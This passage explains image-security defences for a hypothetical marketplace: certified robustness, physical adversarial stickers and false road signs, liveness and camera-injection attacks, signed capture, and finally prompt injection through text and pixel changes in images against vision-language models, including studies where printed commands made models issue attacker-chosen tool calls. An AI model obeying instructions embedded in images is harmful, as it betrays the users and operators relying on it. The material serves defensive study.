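because the seller has to move the picture at least that far to bring the gap to zero. The number $K$ is called a Lipschitz constant.

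Finding a small $K$ for a deep network is difficult. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid $K$, but often one too large to be useful. If each of 50 layers can stretch a change by up to 10%, the product is about 117, even though there may be no change that every layer stretches by the full 10%. Designers therefore build networks from operations that preserve distances exactly, such as rotations, which keep the product at 1.

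*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended this approach to networks with one to two billion weights. Earlier designs mostly stayed below 100 million, partly because keeping the layers distance-preserving during training took a lot of computation. LipNeXt updates each rotation with a small further rotation, which takes little computation to approximate. It also combines information from neighbouring parts of the picture by shifting values sideways, because a shift, unlike most filters, leaves distances unchanged.

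The largest LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. The best earlier result at that radius was 40.7%, from a model that, unlike LipNeXt, was also trained on generated images. Unlike an L-infinity budget, which is often written as a similar fraction, this radius limits the combined change across the whole image. Spread evenly over the input to the marketplace's model, it is less than a tenth of a brightness level per value. At radius 1, a separately trained version of LipNeXt reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the earlier design in the comparison.

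Low accuracy on unmanipulated images is still a serious obstacle. The model built for the smaller radius reached 57.0% and the other 41.0%, compared with 80.9% for the better set of resnet50 weights. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they widened the network, so larger models may narrow the gap.

### Calculating bounds through the network

Other methods take a trained network and calculate how a set of changes to the image can affect its output. The simplest tracks a range for each number. If one input value lies between 0.46 and 0.54 and another between 0.16 and 0.24, their difference lies between 0.22 and 0.38. The software carries such ranges through every layer. If the logit for "prohibited" is still larger than any other in the worst case, this proves that none of the changes can alter the prediction.

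The ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two neurons both compute that difference, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the computed range is −0.16 to 0.16 because the method ignores that both neurons depend on the same inputs. Linear bound propagation avoids this by expressing each neuron's limits as weighted sums of earlier values, so that shared terms cancel.

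Some looseness remains in the bounds at each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative. Branch and bound removes it by splitting the problem into two cases, one with a positive input and one with a negative input. In each case the ReLU is a straight line, so the bounds become tighter. Given enough time, the software finds either a proof or a real counterexample, which is why the approach is called complete verification. It can be slow because 20 splits can produce a million cases.

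Developers of verification tools compare their software in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. In the main track it solved 3,164 tasks, 1,982 of them by proving that the property held.

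The networks are still far from what a marketplace would use. Two vision transformers in the competition have two and three layers and about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the tools had to verify them at a budget of 1/255. The competition also includes a standard ImageNet network with 138 million weights, but its tasks start with changes to a single pixel.

Another set of tasks comes from networks that researchers trained specifically to be easy to verify. With up to 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN established these results on CIFAR-10:

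| Budget (L-infinity) | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the standard network looks more robust than the wide one, but if every case the verifier didn't finish turned out to be robust, the wide network would lead by 74.61% to 72.62%. The verifier's time limit may therefore determine which network looks better. At 8/255, getting a proof clearly means accepting lower accuracy. The best adversarially trained model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack, but nobody has proved the second figure.

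Verification software can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted the results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and recorded one from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the tool in fourth place and 955 from an early prototype. Many tools also model networks using exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds at every step, so a proof with almost no margin may not hold for the program that runs. The competition's organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that other software can check.

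The three routes suit different models:

| Route | Networks it reaches | Work per picture | Example of certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Any, if trained to cope with noise | 1,000 to 100,000 runs | 56.08% on ImageNet, L2 radius 0.14, with 2,000 runs (Zargarbashi and colleagues) |
| Limited sensitivity | Special designs, up to two billion weights | One run | 41.2% on ImageNet, L2 radius 0.14 (Hu and colleagues) |
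| Complete verification | Mostly small networks | Seconds to more than 1,000 seconds | 66.04% on CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 (Ladner and colleagues) |

### Certificates against stickers

A small L2 radius is no help against stickers. *PatchCleanser*, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, uses a different set of changes: anything at all, inside one region of limited size. It covers parts of the picture with blank squares so that, wherever the sticker lies, at least one square hides it completely. For the marketplace's model input and a sticker of up to 50 by 50 pixels, 36 masks of 79 by 79 pixels are enough. The method then works as follows:

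1. Run the model on the 36 masked versions. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each version that disagrees with the majority and add each of the 36 masks to it in turn. If all the new answers match that version's own answer, return it.
3. If no version passes this test, return the majority's answer.

The proof requires the model to classify the picture without the sticker correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks, which takes 666 runs to check. If the seller then adds a sticker, the version whose mask hides it still gets the right answer, whatever second mask the software adds. A version with a wrong answer can't pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the sticker and restores the right answer. If all the versions agree in step 1, their answer is right because one of them hides the sticker. If they disagree and the right answer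 is in the minority, the version that hides the sticker passes step 2 and the method returns its answer. If the right answer is in the majority, no wrong answer passes step 2, and step 3 returns the right one.

One round would not be enough to find the right answer, because when a single version disagrees, its mask may have covered either the sticker or the object.

PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. In 2023, Saha and colleagues raised certified accuracy against a 3% patch from 58.1% to 62.3% by training a model with masks placed where they did the most harm. *PatchCURE* (Xiang and colleagues, 2024) lets a defender give up some robustness for speed.

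The marketplace should not copy the method unchanged. If a knife fits into a square of 50 by 50 pixels, one of the masks covers it completely. The model then classifies the masked image as "permitted", whichever second mask the software adds. The masked image therefore passes step 2, and the method returns "permitted" even when there is no sticker.

A simpler rule suits the marketplace better, because sellers gain only from hiding prohibited goods, not from making umbrellas look prohibited. The software runs the model on the 36 masked versions and sends the listing to a reviewer if the model flags any of them. One of the masks covers the sticker, so the seller fails whenever the model recognises the knife in the rest of the picture. At 5 milliseconds per run, this takes about 50 hours of processor time a day, or just over two processors running continuously. The main drawback is probably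 false alarms, since each honest photograph now has 36 chances to cause one. The guarantee no longer holds if the seller uses a larger sticker, puts two far apart, or places one so close to the knife that the mask hides both.

### What a certificate is worth to the marketplace

L2 certificates are much less useful here than the mask test. They apply to the model input, so they don't protect against photographs that become identical after resizing. They also don't necessarily cover harmless differences in software. If two decoders produced model inputs that differed by one brightness level at every value, the distance between the inputs would be 1.5, more than twice the radius of 0.64. Brightening a photograph by 5% of the full range moves the input by a distance of about 19.

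A certified prediction can also be wrong. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified predictions for 70.06% of the pictures at a radius of 0.14, but only 56.08% were both certified and correct, so about one in five certified predictions was wrong. Attackers can cause such errors deliberately. In *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020), Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein changed pictures by more than the certified radius, in ways that were hard for people to notice, and the altered pictures received certificates for the wrong class.

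Using certificates to decide which listings go live would also take a lot of reviewers' time. If 30% of uploads failed to get one, as in that test, reviewers would have to check 300,000 photographs a day, which would take 2,500 hours at 30 seconds each. The checks would stop only sellers who keep their changes below the radius, and no seller has a reason to do that.

Researchers who work on certificates can reply that a lower bound is still useful because it doesn't fall when someone invents a better attack. Hong and colleagues also point out that a model may resist many changes outside the certified radius. Proofs can also cover changes that aren't defined by a norm. The 2026 competition includes tasks in which a camera moves or turns slightly, and others in which a generator slants handwritten digits. But the camera tasks involve movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, and the digit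 tasks cover only the distortions that the generator can produce.

The reply is strongest where the set of inputs covered by the proof matches those that can occur in practice. The competition's aircraft networks, which advise pilots how to avoid collisions, have only five inputs, so a proof can cover whole ranges of flight situations. No one can specify in this way every photograph in which a buyer would still recognise the knife. The marketplace should therefore try the mask test on uploads from new accounts, where stickers are a realistic threat, and wait to use L2 certificates until they cover changes that a seller would make.

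## Securing systems whose images come from a camera

Some systems take their own pictures. A car has a camera behind the windscreen, and a bank's app can open the customer's phone camera. Nobody can upload a file to such a system, but an attacker still has three ways to influence what the software receives:

- altering the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign
- a presentation attack, which means showing the camera a photograph, screen, mask or other artefact in place of the real subject
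- camera-feed injection, which means replacing the camera's data with prepared images before the software receives them

A defence against one of these attacks may not work against the others. For example, software that detects the flatness of a printed photograph will miss a sticker on a real road sign or a video fed into the system without passing through the camera.

### Making a printed object work from every angle

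In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the printable patch. In any scene, it made classifiers ignore the rest of the picture and report a class the attacker had chosen. They pointed out that someone could share such a patch online for others to print and use without technical skill.

A pattern calculated for one photograph usually stops working when the camera moves, because each printed dot then falls on different pixels at a different brightness. The attacker therefore optimises the pattern for many simulated photographs, averaging over random transformations as in attacks on random filters. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to solid objects, including a toy turtle designed to make a classifier mistake it for a rifle.

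They started with a computer model of the turtle and its texture $x$, the colours of its surface. For a given position of the turtle and the camera, simple rendering software calculates each pixel as a weighted sum of texture colours, so the whole picture is

$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

where $M$ depends on the angle and distance, and $b$ is the background. Because this formula is linear, the software can easily work out how each texture colour affects the classifier's answer. The attack looks for the altered texture $x'$ that maximises

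$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\log P(\text{rifle} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

Here $P$ is the classifier's score for "rifle", $d$ measures how different the altered turtle looks, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. At every step, the software renders a batch of 40 views with varying angles, distances, lighting and backgrounds, then adjusts the texture to raise the average. For the printed turtle, the researchers also simulated camera noise and the 3D printer's colour errors.

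The researchers then photographed the printed turtle 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong class 16 times and a turtle twice. A baseball designed to pass as an espresso succeeded in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier had recognised unaltered copies of both objects every time. The researchers had the classifier's weights, which an attacker would rarely have for a commercial product. They also found that fooling the classifier under a wider range of viewing conditions generally requires a more visible change to the object.

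### Testing stickers on commercial cars

Attacks on road signs had mostly been tested on academic models until 2024, when *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues) tested them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The four came from a list of five, including a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry, but the researchers did not say which one they left out. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, giving five combinations of car and sign.

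The team recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign. They computed each sticker on two public models, because they didn't have the manufacturers' weights. They tested 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car, with three drives for each across the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

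Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer to other models. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, and both worked on all three drives. One used an attack with a reported transfer rate of 18.9%, so success on academic models did not predict which car would be vulnerable. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

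Three drives per combination are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. A sticker that worked half the time would still fail on all three drives one time in eight. The cars also moved at only 5 miles per hour, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. This gave them more time to recognise the sign, so hiding it may be easier on a real road.

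Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were keeping signs in memory after detecting them. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps an object it can no longer detect in memory for no more than three seconds.

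To fool a car with such a memory, a sticker must keep the car from recognising the sign during the whole approach, whereas a false sign has to succeed only once. But memory doesn't fully explain the results, because the car without it resisted every sticker and the only car that the stickers fooled had it.

### Why success per frame is misleading

Researchers usually report the share of video frames in which an attack works. Suppose a car has 20 frames in which to recognise a stop sign, and a sticker hides the sign in each frame with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is

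$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames therefore hides it on only 12% of drives, if one recognised frame is enough for the car to remember it. Under the same assumptions, a false sign that fools the car in 10% of frames succeeds on 88% of drives. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real frames are not independent, and the success rate for hiding would probably be between 12% and 90%.

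Wang and colleagues proposed a success measure that takes memory into account. They divide the approach into $n$ sections of equal length and measure the share of frames $f_i$ in which the attack works in each. If the car can see the sign from a distance $d$, drives at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to memorise a sign, it has $m = d/(vt)$ chances to do so. The estimated success rates are

$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}, \qquad \text{false sign} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,m/n}$$

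With five chances and an attack that works half the time, hiding succeeds on 3.1% of drives and a false sign on 96.9%.

The researchers applied the measure to stop-sign attacks, using printed patterns that they had filmed outdoors. Even when attackers had the model's weights, success was much lower than the figures per frame suggested:

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success per drive |
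|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, so the car has a good chance of recognising the sign at close range. The average success rate does not show this difference. On models whose weights the attacker did not have, the three attacks had an average estimated success rate of 12.6%. A version of SIB that creates false stop signs had an estimated success rate of 64.2% on those models, compared with 12.4% for hiding signs.

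These estimates depend heavily on the memorisation time, which the researchers know only to be at most one second. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers the last 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. An attack that works 90% of the time hides the sign on 79% of drives if the car needs a full second to memorise it, but on less than 1% if the car needs a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range, so their measure is better for comparing attacks than for predicting what a particular car will do.

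### False signs and moving patches

Newer research focuses on false signs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make posters that cars mistake for road signs but people don't. The attack exploits a difference in how people and models recognise a stop sign. When the researchers left out the word "STOP", only 19% of people still recognised the sign, but the model still detected it in 82% of the images. Leaving out the usual shape reduced the model's detection rate to 62%.

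In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the new posters for real stop signs, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. However, only 41% thought the posters looked like something they might see in daily life, so many drivers would probably notice them.

The researchers then drove two commercial cars past posters imitating a speed limit of 5 km/h or a children-crossing sign, ten times for each scenario. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. This fits the prediction that a system that remembers signs is easier to fool with false ones. The researchers measured only what appeared on the dashboard or central screen, on one kind of day and for two sign types. In a separate simulation, a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while posters made with older methods never did, mostly because the car recognised them too late.

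Against three defences that look for patches, the attack still succeeded in 83%, 58% and 44% of cases respectively. The defence with the lowest figure also reduced the recognition of genuine signs to 4%, which makes it useless in a car. The certified mask test for stickers doesn't solve this problem either, because the whole poster is the false object and no sign remains once a mask covers it.

*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to study how well altered surfaces hide objects from detectors. It tested 86 combinations of object, camera path, weather, detector and attack method. The attack suppressed detection in 40 of them, including all eight with traffic lights and three of the ten with stop signs, but none of the ten with fire hydrants. It succeeded in 78% of cases with a fixed, raised camera but in 20% when the camera flew over the scene.

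The same study tested patterns for hiding a car. Several worked in all or most weather conditions when the camera stood still, but all of them became much weaker when the camera moved. The weather results may exaggerate how well the patterns work, because a random pattern also hid the car almost completely in five of the nine conditions. Tests of an attack should therefore always include a random pattern of the same size for comparison.

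A patch on a vehicle directly ahead stays at a similar distance and angle to the camera, which avoids part of the difficulty with moving cameras. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives in front of a self-driving car and displays patches chosen to steer it along a different route. The attack brought the car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes. The researchers also demonstrated it on a small model car, but not on a production vehicle.

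Attackers can also alter a scene with light. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected false lane lines in front of a small robot car, which then steered away from its normal path. The car relied on a single camera, had no defences and moved at walking pace, so the result is weak evidence about commercial cars. Against vision-language models, attackers can also put written instructions on a sign, which calls for different defences.

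### Checking that a live person is in front of the camera

Suppose the marketplace wants to stop banned sellers from opening new accounts, which cost them only $20 each. It could ask every new seller to photograph an identity document and record a short video of their face. The software would then check that the faces match and that the video shows a live person.

The second check, for liveness, takes two main forms. In an active check, the system instructs the person to do something unpredictable, such as turning their head in a random direction, or flashes random colours on the phone's screen and detects their reflection on the face. A passive check requires no action from the person. The system analyses the images for signs of an artefact, such as the edge of a mask, the fine grid of a screen or a face without depth. Active checks make it harder to reuse an old recording, but they take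 longer and exclude some people with disabilities.

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how laboratories test such checks and report the results. Testers hold artefacts in front of the camera and calculate an error rate for each type $k$, such as paper photographs or silicone masks:

$$\text{APCER}_k = \frac{\text{attacks of type } k \text{ classified as genuine}}{\text{all attacks of type } k}$$

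A second rate, BPCER, is the share of genuine attempts that the check wrongly classifies as attacks. The standard also defines measures for the whole system, because a mask has to pass both the face match and the liveness check.

Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attempts with each of six artefact types, and the check accepts 30 of the attempts with silicone masks and rejects all the others. The overall error rate is 3.3%, but the rate for masks is 20%, and a fraudster will choose the mask. Even for the other five types, zero successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true error rate of about 2%. ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't set a pass mark, so a statement that a product was tested to it means little without the error rates and the list of artefacts.

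The marketplace should also ask for the BPCER. If 5,000 honest sellers a day try to open accounts and the BPCER is 2%, the check will reject 100 of them, and they will need another way to prove who they are.

### Replacing the camera's data

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks presented to the capture device, so it excludes camera-feed injection, in which the attacker's video bypasses that device. On a computer, the attacker can install a virtual camera, a program that plays a file or a live face swap and that other software treats as a webcam. On a phone, the attacker can modify the operating system or run the app in an emulator, which imitates a phone on a computer.

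A product could therefore reject every mask in the laboratory and still accept an injected video. The video has no mask edges or screen grid, and with a live face swap the attacker can turn their head whenever the app prompts them to. Some liveness checks may detect flaws in the generated face, but a presentation-attack test doesn't measure how often they do.

The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, addresses this gap, and ISO has begun work on an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456. The European document distinguishes the method of injection, such as a virtual camera, from the injected material, such as a face swap. Testers need to vary both, because a system that blocks one well-known virtual camera may accept the same video through a modified phone, and a system that recognises face swaps from one program may miss those made with another.

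Public evidence on how often fraudsters succeed is poor. In 2025, iProov described a tool that injected face-swapped video on jailbroken iPhones, whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions. This shows that such tools exist for phones as well as computers. But iProov sells protection against them, and finding a tool doesn't show how many accounts criminals opened with it.

An attacker who has already broken into a car's software can also inject images. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on their robot car with ten trials per attack. Calculating a PGD attack on board changed the steering considerably, but it also increased processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, which a monitor could easily detect. Inserting ready-made road pictures left the frame rate near normal, so an attacker who prepares the images elsewhere would avoid this detection. Changing the steering command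 after the model had produced it disturbed the steering most and needed almost no extra computation. Protecting only the link from the camera to the model would not prevent this last attack.

### What a signed photograph proves

A digital signature can show that a picture has not changed since a particular device signed it. C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes the most widely used standard, whose records also go by the name Content Credentials. A camera that follows it works like this:

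1. The camera takes the picture and computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. It puts the hash into a record, which can also contain the time, the camera model and any edits.
3. It signs the record with a secret key stored in the camera.
4. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and a certificate that links this key to the manufacturer.

A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the key signed the record and that the picture still matches that record. The time and other details in the record are only as reliable as the device that entered them.

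Device attestation adds evidence about the phone. The marketplace's server sends a random number, and the phone's protected hardware signs it together with a statement about the app and the operating system. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old statement. Attestation makes virtual cameras and emulators much harder to use, but it may miss a new way of modifying the phone. It also doesn't help if the marketplace lets people use a web browser instead of the app, because a virtual camera looks much like a real one in a browser.

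A camera's signature does not prove that the scene was real. The signature will be valid even if a seller photographs a forged picture displayed on a good monitor, or lays an adversarial sticker beside the knife before taking the photograph. Still, signed capture forces an attacker who would have injected data to put something physical in front of the camera instead, which a liveness check may detect.

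Cameras that sign their pictures have failed in practice. In 2010 and 2011, the software company ElcomSoft extracted secret keys from older Canon and Nikon authentication systems and used them to forge pictures that passed verification. In 2025, a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III could sign a picture it had not taken. The camera's multiple-exposure function combined an unsigned image from the memory card with a new exposure and signed the result, so an attacker didn't need the key. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

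The marketplace therefore has to check for revoked certificates. It also has to verify the signature before it converts an upload into its standard pixel array, because the conversion changes the data so that it no longer matches the hash. Verification should run in the isolated process with the decoder, like the other checks on the original file. A missing signature isn't a sign of fraud, because many honest sellers have phones that don't sign pictures.

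### Choosing a combination of defences

Requiring agreement over several frames helps against false signs but makes real ones easier to hide. In the earlier example, a false sign with a 10% chance of fooling the car in each of 20 frames succeeded on 88% of drives, and a sticker with a 90% chance of hiding a real sign in each frame succeeded on 12%. If the car ignores a sign until it has recognised it in three frames, the false sign succeeds on only 32% of drives, but the sticker succeeds on 68%. The designer can set the threshold for each sign according to the harm that missing it or wrongly obeying it would cause. One sighting may be enough for a stop sign at a junction, while a limit of 5 km/h on a motorway should need much more evidence.

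A second sensor helps most when it measures something the attack doesn't change. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can show that there is no solid object where the camera has detected a pedestrian. It is much less useful for road signs, because a poster on a board has nearly the same shape as a real sign.

Systems with several sensors also need a rule for combining their data. In one common design, the software matches an object from the lidar with one from the camera if their outlines overlap enough. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' sensors and found that only a few had examined this step. They warn that attackers can target the matching rule, and simulated an attack that coordinated an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create an object that wasn't there. Such an attack takes more equipment and better timing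 than using a poster, so a second sensor still makes an attack harder.

Map data can expose a false sign because the attacker's poster doesn't change the map. But maps are often out of date at roadworks, so when the map and the sign disagree, the car should be more cautious rather than ignore the sign. Perhaps few cars use this check today. Wang and colleagues confirmed sign recognition in 13 car brands, and for 12 of them found no evidence that it used anything except the camera.

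The defences cover different attacks:

| Defence | Altered scene | Artefact shown to the camera | Injected data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over time | Helps against brief false signs | Helps if an artefact looks wrong when it moves | Little help against a consistent video | Can make real objects easier to hide |
| Second sensor | Helps against false obstacles | Can detect a flat photograph or screen | Helps only if the attacker can't inject its data too | The rule for combining sensors becomes a target |
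| Map data | Helps against false or hidden signs | No help with faces | Can expose an implausible location | Maps go out of date |
| Controlled capture, with a trusted app and random instructions | Limits preparation, but stickers still work | Makes old recordings harder to reuse | Helps if attestation works | Excludes some devices and users |
| Signatures | No help | No help | Strong if the device signs the right data | Stolen keys and faulty cameras |

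Controlled capture is the most useful of these for the marketplace. The marketplace could require the 20,000 daily uploads from new accounts to come from its own app, with attestation and a random instruction such as turning the item over. Unless sellers defeated the app, they could no longer edit the pixels after taking the photograph or exploit the file format. They could still use stickers or photograph a screen, so these uploads would also need the mask test. The marketplace should try the requirement on a small share of new sellers first, because some honest sellers will give up when they can't use the photographs they already have.

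## Using models that read text inside images

Hiding a stop sign from a classifier takes a carefully calculated pattern, but a few ordinary words on a sign may be enough to mislead a model that can read text. A marketplace that replaces its classifier with a vision-language model has the same problem, because sellers can put any text in their photographs.

### What changes when the model can read

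A vision-language model's image encoder turns each part of the picture into a list of numbers, called a token. The software converts these tokens into the format that the language model uses for words. NVIDIA explains that PaliGemma 2, the model in its traffic-light demonstration, then joins them to the tokens of the written question. The language model processes the whole sequence and produces its answer one token at a time. If $v$ stands for the picture's tokens, $q$ for the question's and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the answer's, the probability of an answer is

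$$P(y \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, v, q)$$

Every part of the answer depends on both the picture and the question $q$, and nothing in the formula restricts instructions to $q$. Training makes a model more likely to treat text in a picture as information rather than as instructions, but it doesn't guarantee this.

The answer is also open-ended. The marketplace's classifier has two possible answers, while a model that picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{50}$ possible ten-token answers. Some of these may be tool calls, which are structured commands that other software carries out, for example to send a message or change a file.

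An attacker can exploit a model that reads text inside images by using a written label to make it misidentify an object, writing text that it follows as an instruction, or changing pixels to steer its answer without any readable text.

### Misleading labels

In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, classify the object as whatever was written on the label. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes this work and cites SCAM, a later benchmark of real photographs in which misleading text reduced accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models.

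Many vision-language models use CLIP as their image encoder. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to parts of the encoder that respond strongly to written words. Adjusting those parts, without retraining, made several models substantially more accurate on pictures with misleading text. The marketplace could try this on an open model, but a commercial service doesn't give customers access to the encoder.

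A knife seller could use this weakness by placing a card that reads "plastic toy" beside the blade. *QuISE* (2026) distinguishes such text, which the model takes as evidence about the picture, from text that the model follows as an instruction. The marketplace needs to treat the two differently because the model never has to follow instructions in a photograph but often has to read the text in one. For example, the label on a box may be the only sign that a product is a prescription medicine.

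### Written commands

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested written signs against three systems built on vision-language models, adding the signs digitally to simulated scenes and street photographs. One chose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, one searched for a police car from the air, and one, DriveLM, chose a car's next manoeuvre. The attacker knew the task and the operator's instructions but not the model's weights. An automatic search chose the wording and colours of each sign so that it would work in many pictures of a scene. The researchers then tested the signs on new pictures and counted how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted:

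| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL2.5, an open model, often gave the wrong answer even with no sign in the picture, so the driving sign raised its rate of wrong answers by only about 18 percentage points. On the pictures used in the search, GPT-4o's figures were 72.8% for landing and 81.8% for driving. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for landing, perhaps from an earlier version of the paper.

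The wording of the text in the image mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 25.5% of the time with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 6.3% of the time with poorly chosen words in optimised colours. Optimising both raised the success rate to 72.8%.

Burbano and colleagues also ran a physical test, placing printed signs in front of a small robot car whose path was blocked by another vehicle. GPT-4o output a decision to go in 4.3% of cases without a sign and in 87.8% with a sign on the vehicle ahead. That sign gave a command, "PROCEED ONWARD", whereas the police-car test put a misleading label, "POLICE SANTA CRUZ", on a civilian car. The study's headline success rates include both kinds of sign, so they don't show how often the models followed a command.

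In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obey text in images. A user asked an ordinary question about a picture, and the attacker could only add a line of text to that picture. In at least 47% of cases, the added line made the model issue a harmful tool call with exactly the name and details the attacker had chosen. Attempts to make the model reveal private information succeeded considerably more often. Older methods of writing instructions into pictures succeeded at most 18% of the time on these models.

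The attacker in that study could see the model's responses and reword the line repeatedly. The marketplace's sellers see only whether a listing goes live, which should make the attack harder. But if the marketplace uses a commercial model, a seller can open an account with the same provider and test different wordings there. Chen and colleagues found that some of their pictures also worked with other questions and other commercial models.

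Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found that different models are vulnerable to different text, and concluded that no single defence suits them all. A result for GPT-5.5 is therefore a poor guide to another model, so the marketplace has to test the model it plans to use.

### Pixel changes without readable text

NVIDIA's engineers needed PaliGemma 2's weights to change its answer from "stop" to "go". *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack intended to work without the target model's weights and to change both what the model recognises and which question it answers. In one test, the user asked whether any bicycles were visible, and the researchers tried to make the model respond as if the user had asked about an animal and the picture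 showed a cat.

The attack computes changes to a picture using the middle layers of an open model, where information from the picture and the question combine. It then uses the altered picture on another model. With changes of about 16/255, it succeeded in 66.36% of cases on average across six open models and three sets of pictures.

That average overstates the success an attacker could expect, because for each target it uses the source model that worked best, which an attacker wouldn't know in advance. On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six targets, success rates ranged from 12.75% to 29.41%. The tests did not include any commercial models.

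They did test five defences. On the model used to compute the changes, where the attack otherwise always worked, the results were:

| Defence | Attack success across the three sets of pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Asking about parts of the picture, then correcting the answer | 53% to 72% |
| Rotating the picture by up to 15 degrees | 23% to 33% |
| Random resizing and padding | 14% to 33% |
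| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 13% to 21% |
| Majority vote over five copies, each with 20% of the pixels blacked out | 0% to 5% |

The vote's impressive result came against an attacker who had not prepared for it. Yang and colleagues had designed the changes to withstand rotation, scaling, blur and noise, but not compression or missing pixels. An attacker who also accounted for those two when calculating the changes could probably regain some of the lost success rate, as attackers have done with other filters.

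In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested an attack on commercial models. They altered 100 pictures by up to 16/255 so that a model would describe a different picture of their choosing. They prepared the attack without querying the target models, and report success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Their test for success was lenient, requiring a similarity of only 0.3 out of 1 between the two descriptions. The descriptions included all three of the chosen picture's keywords in only 19%, 16% and 10% of cases. Chen and colleagues, who required an exact harmful output, measured a 0% success rate for the two transferred pixel attacks they tried. It seems much easier to make a model describe the wrong object than to make it issue a precise command, but a wrong description is enough for someone trying to sell a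 knife on the marketplace.

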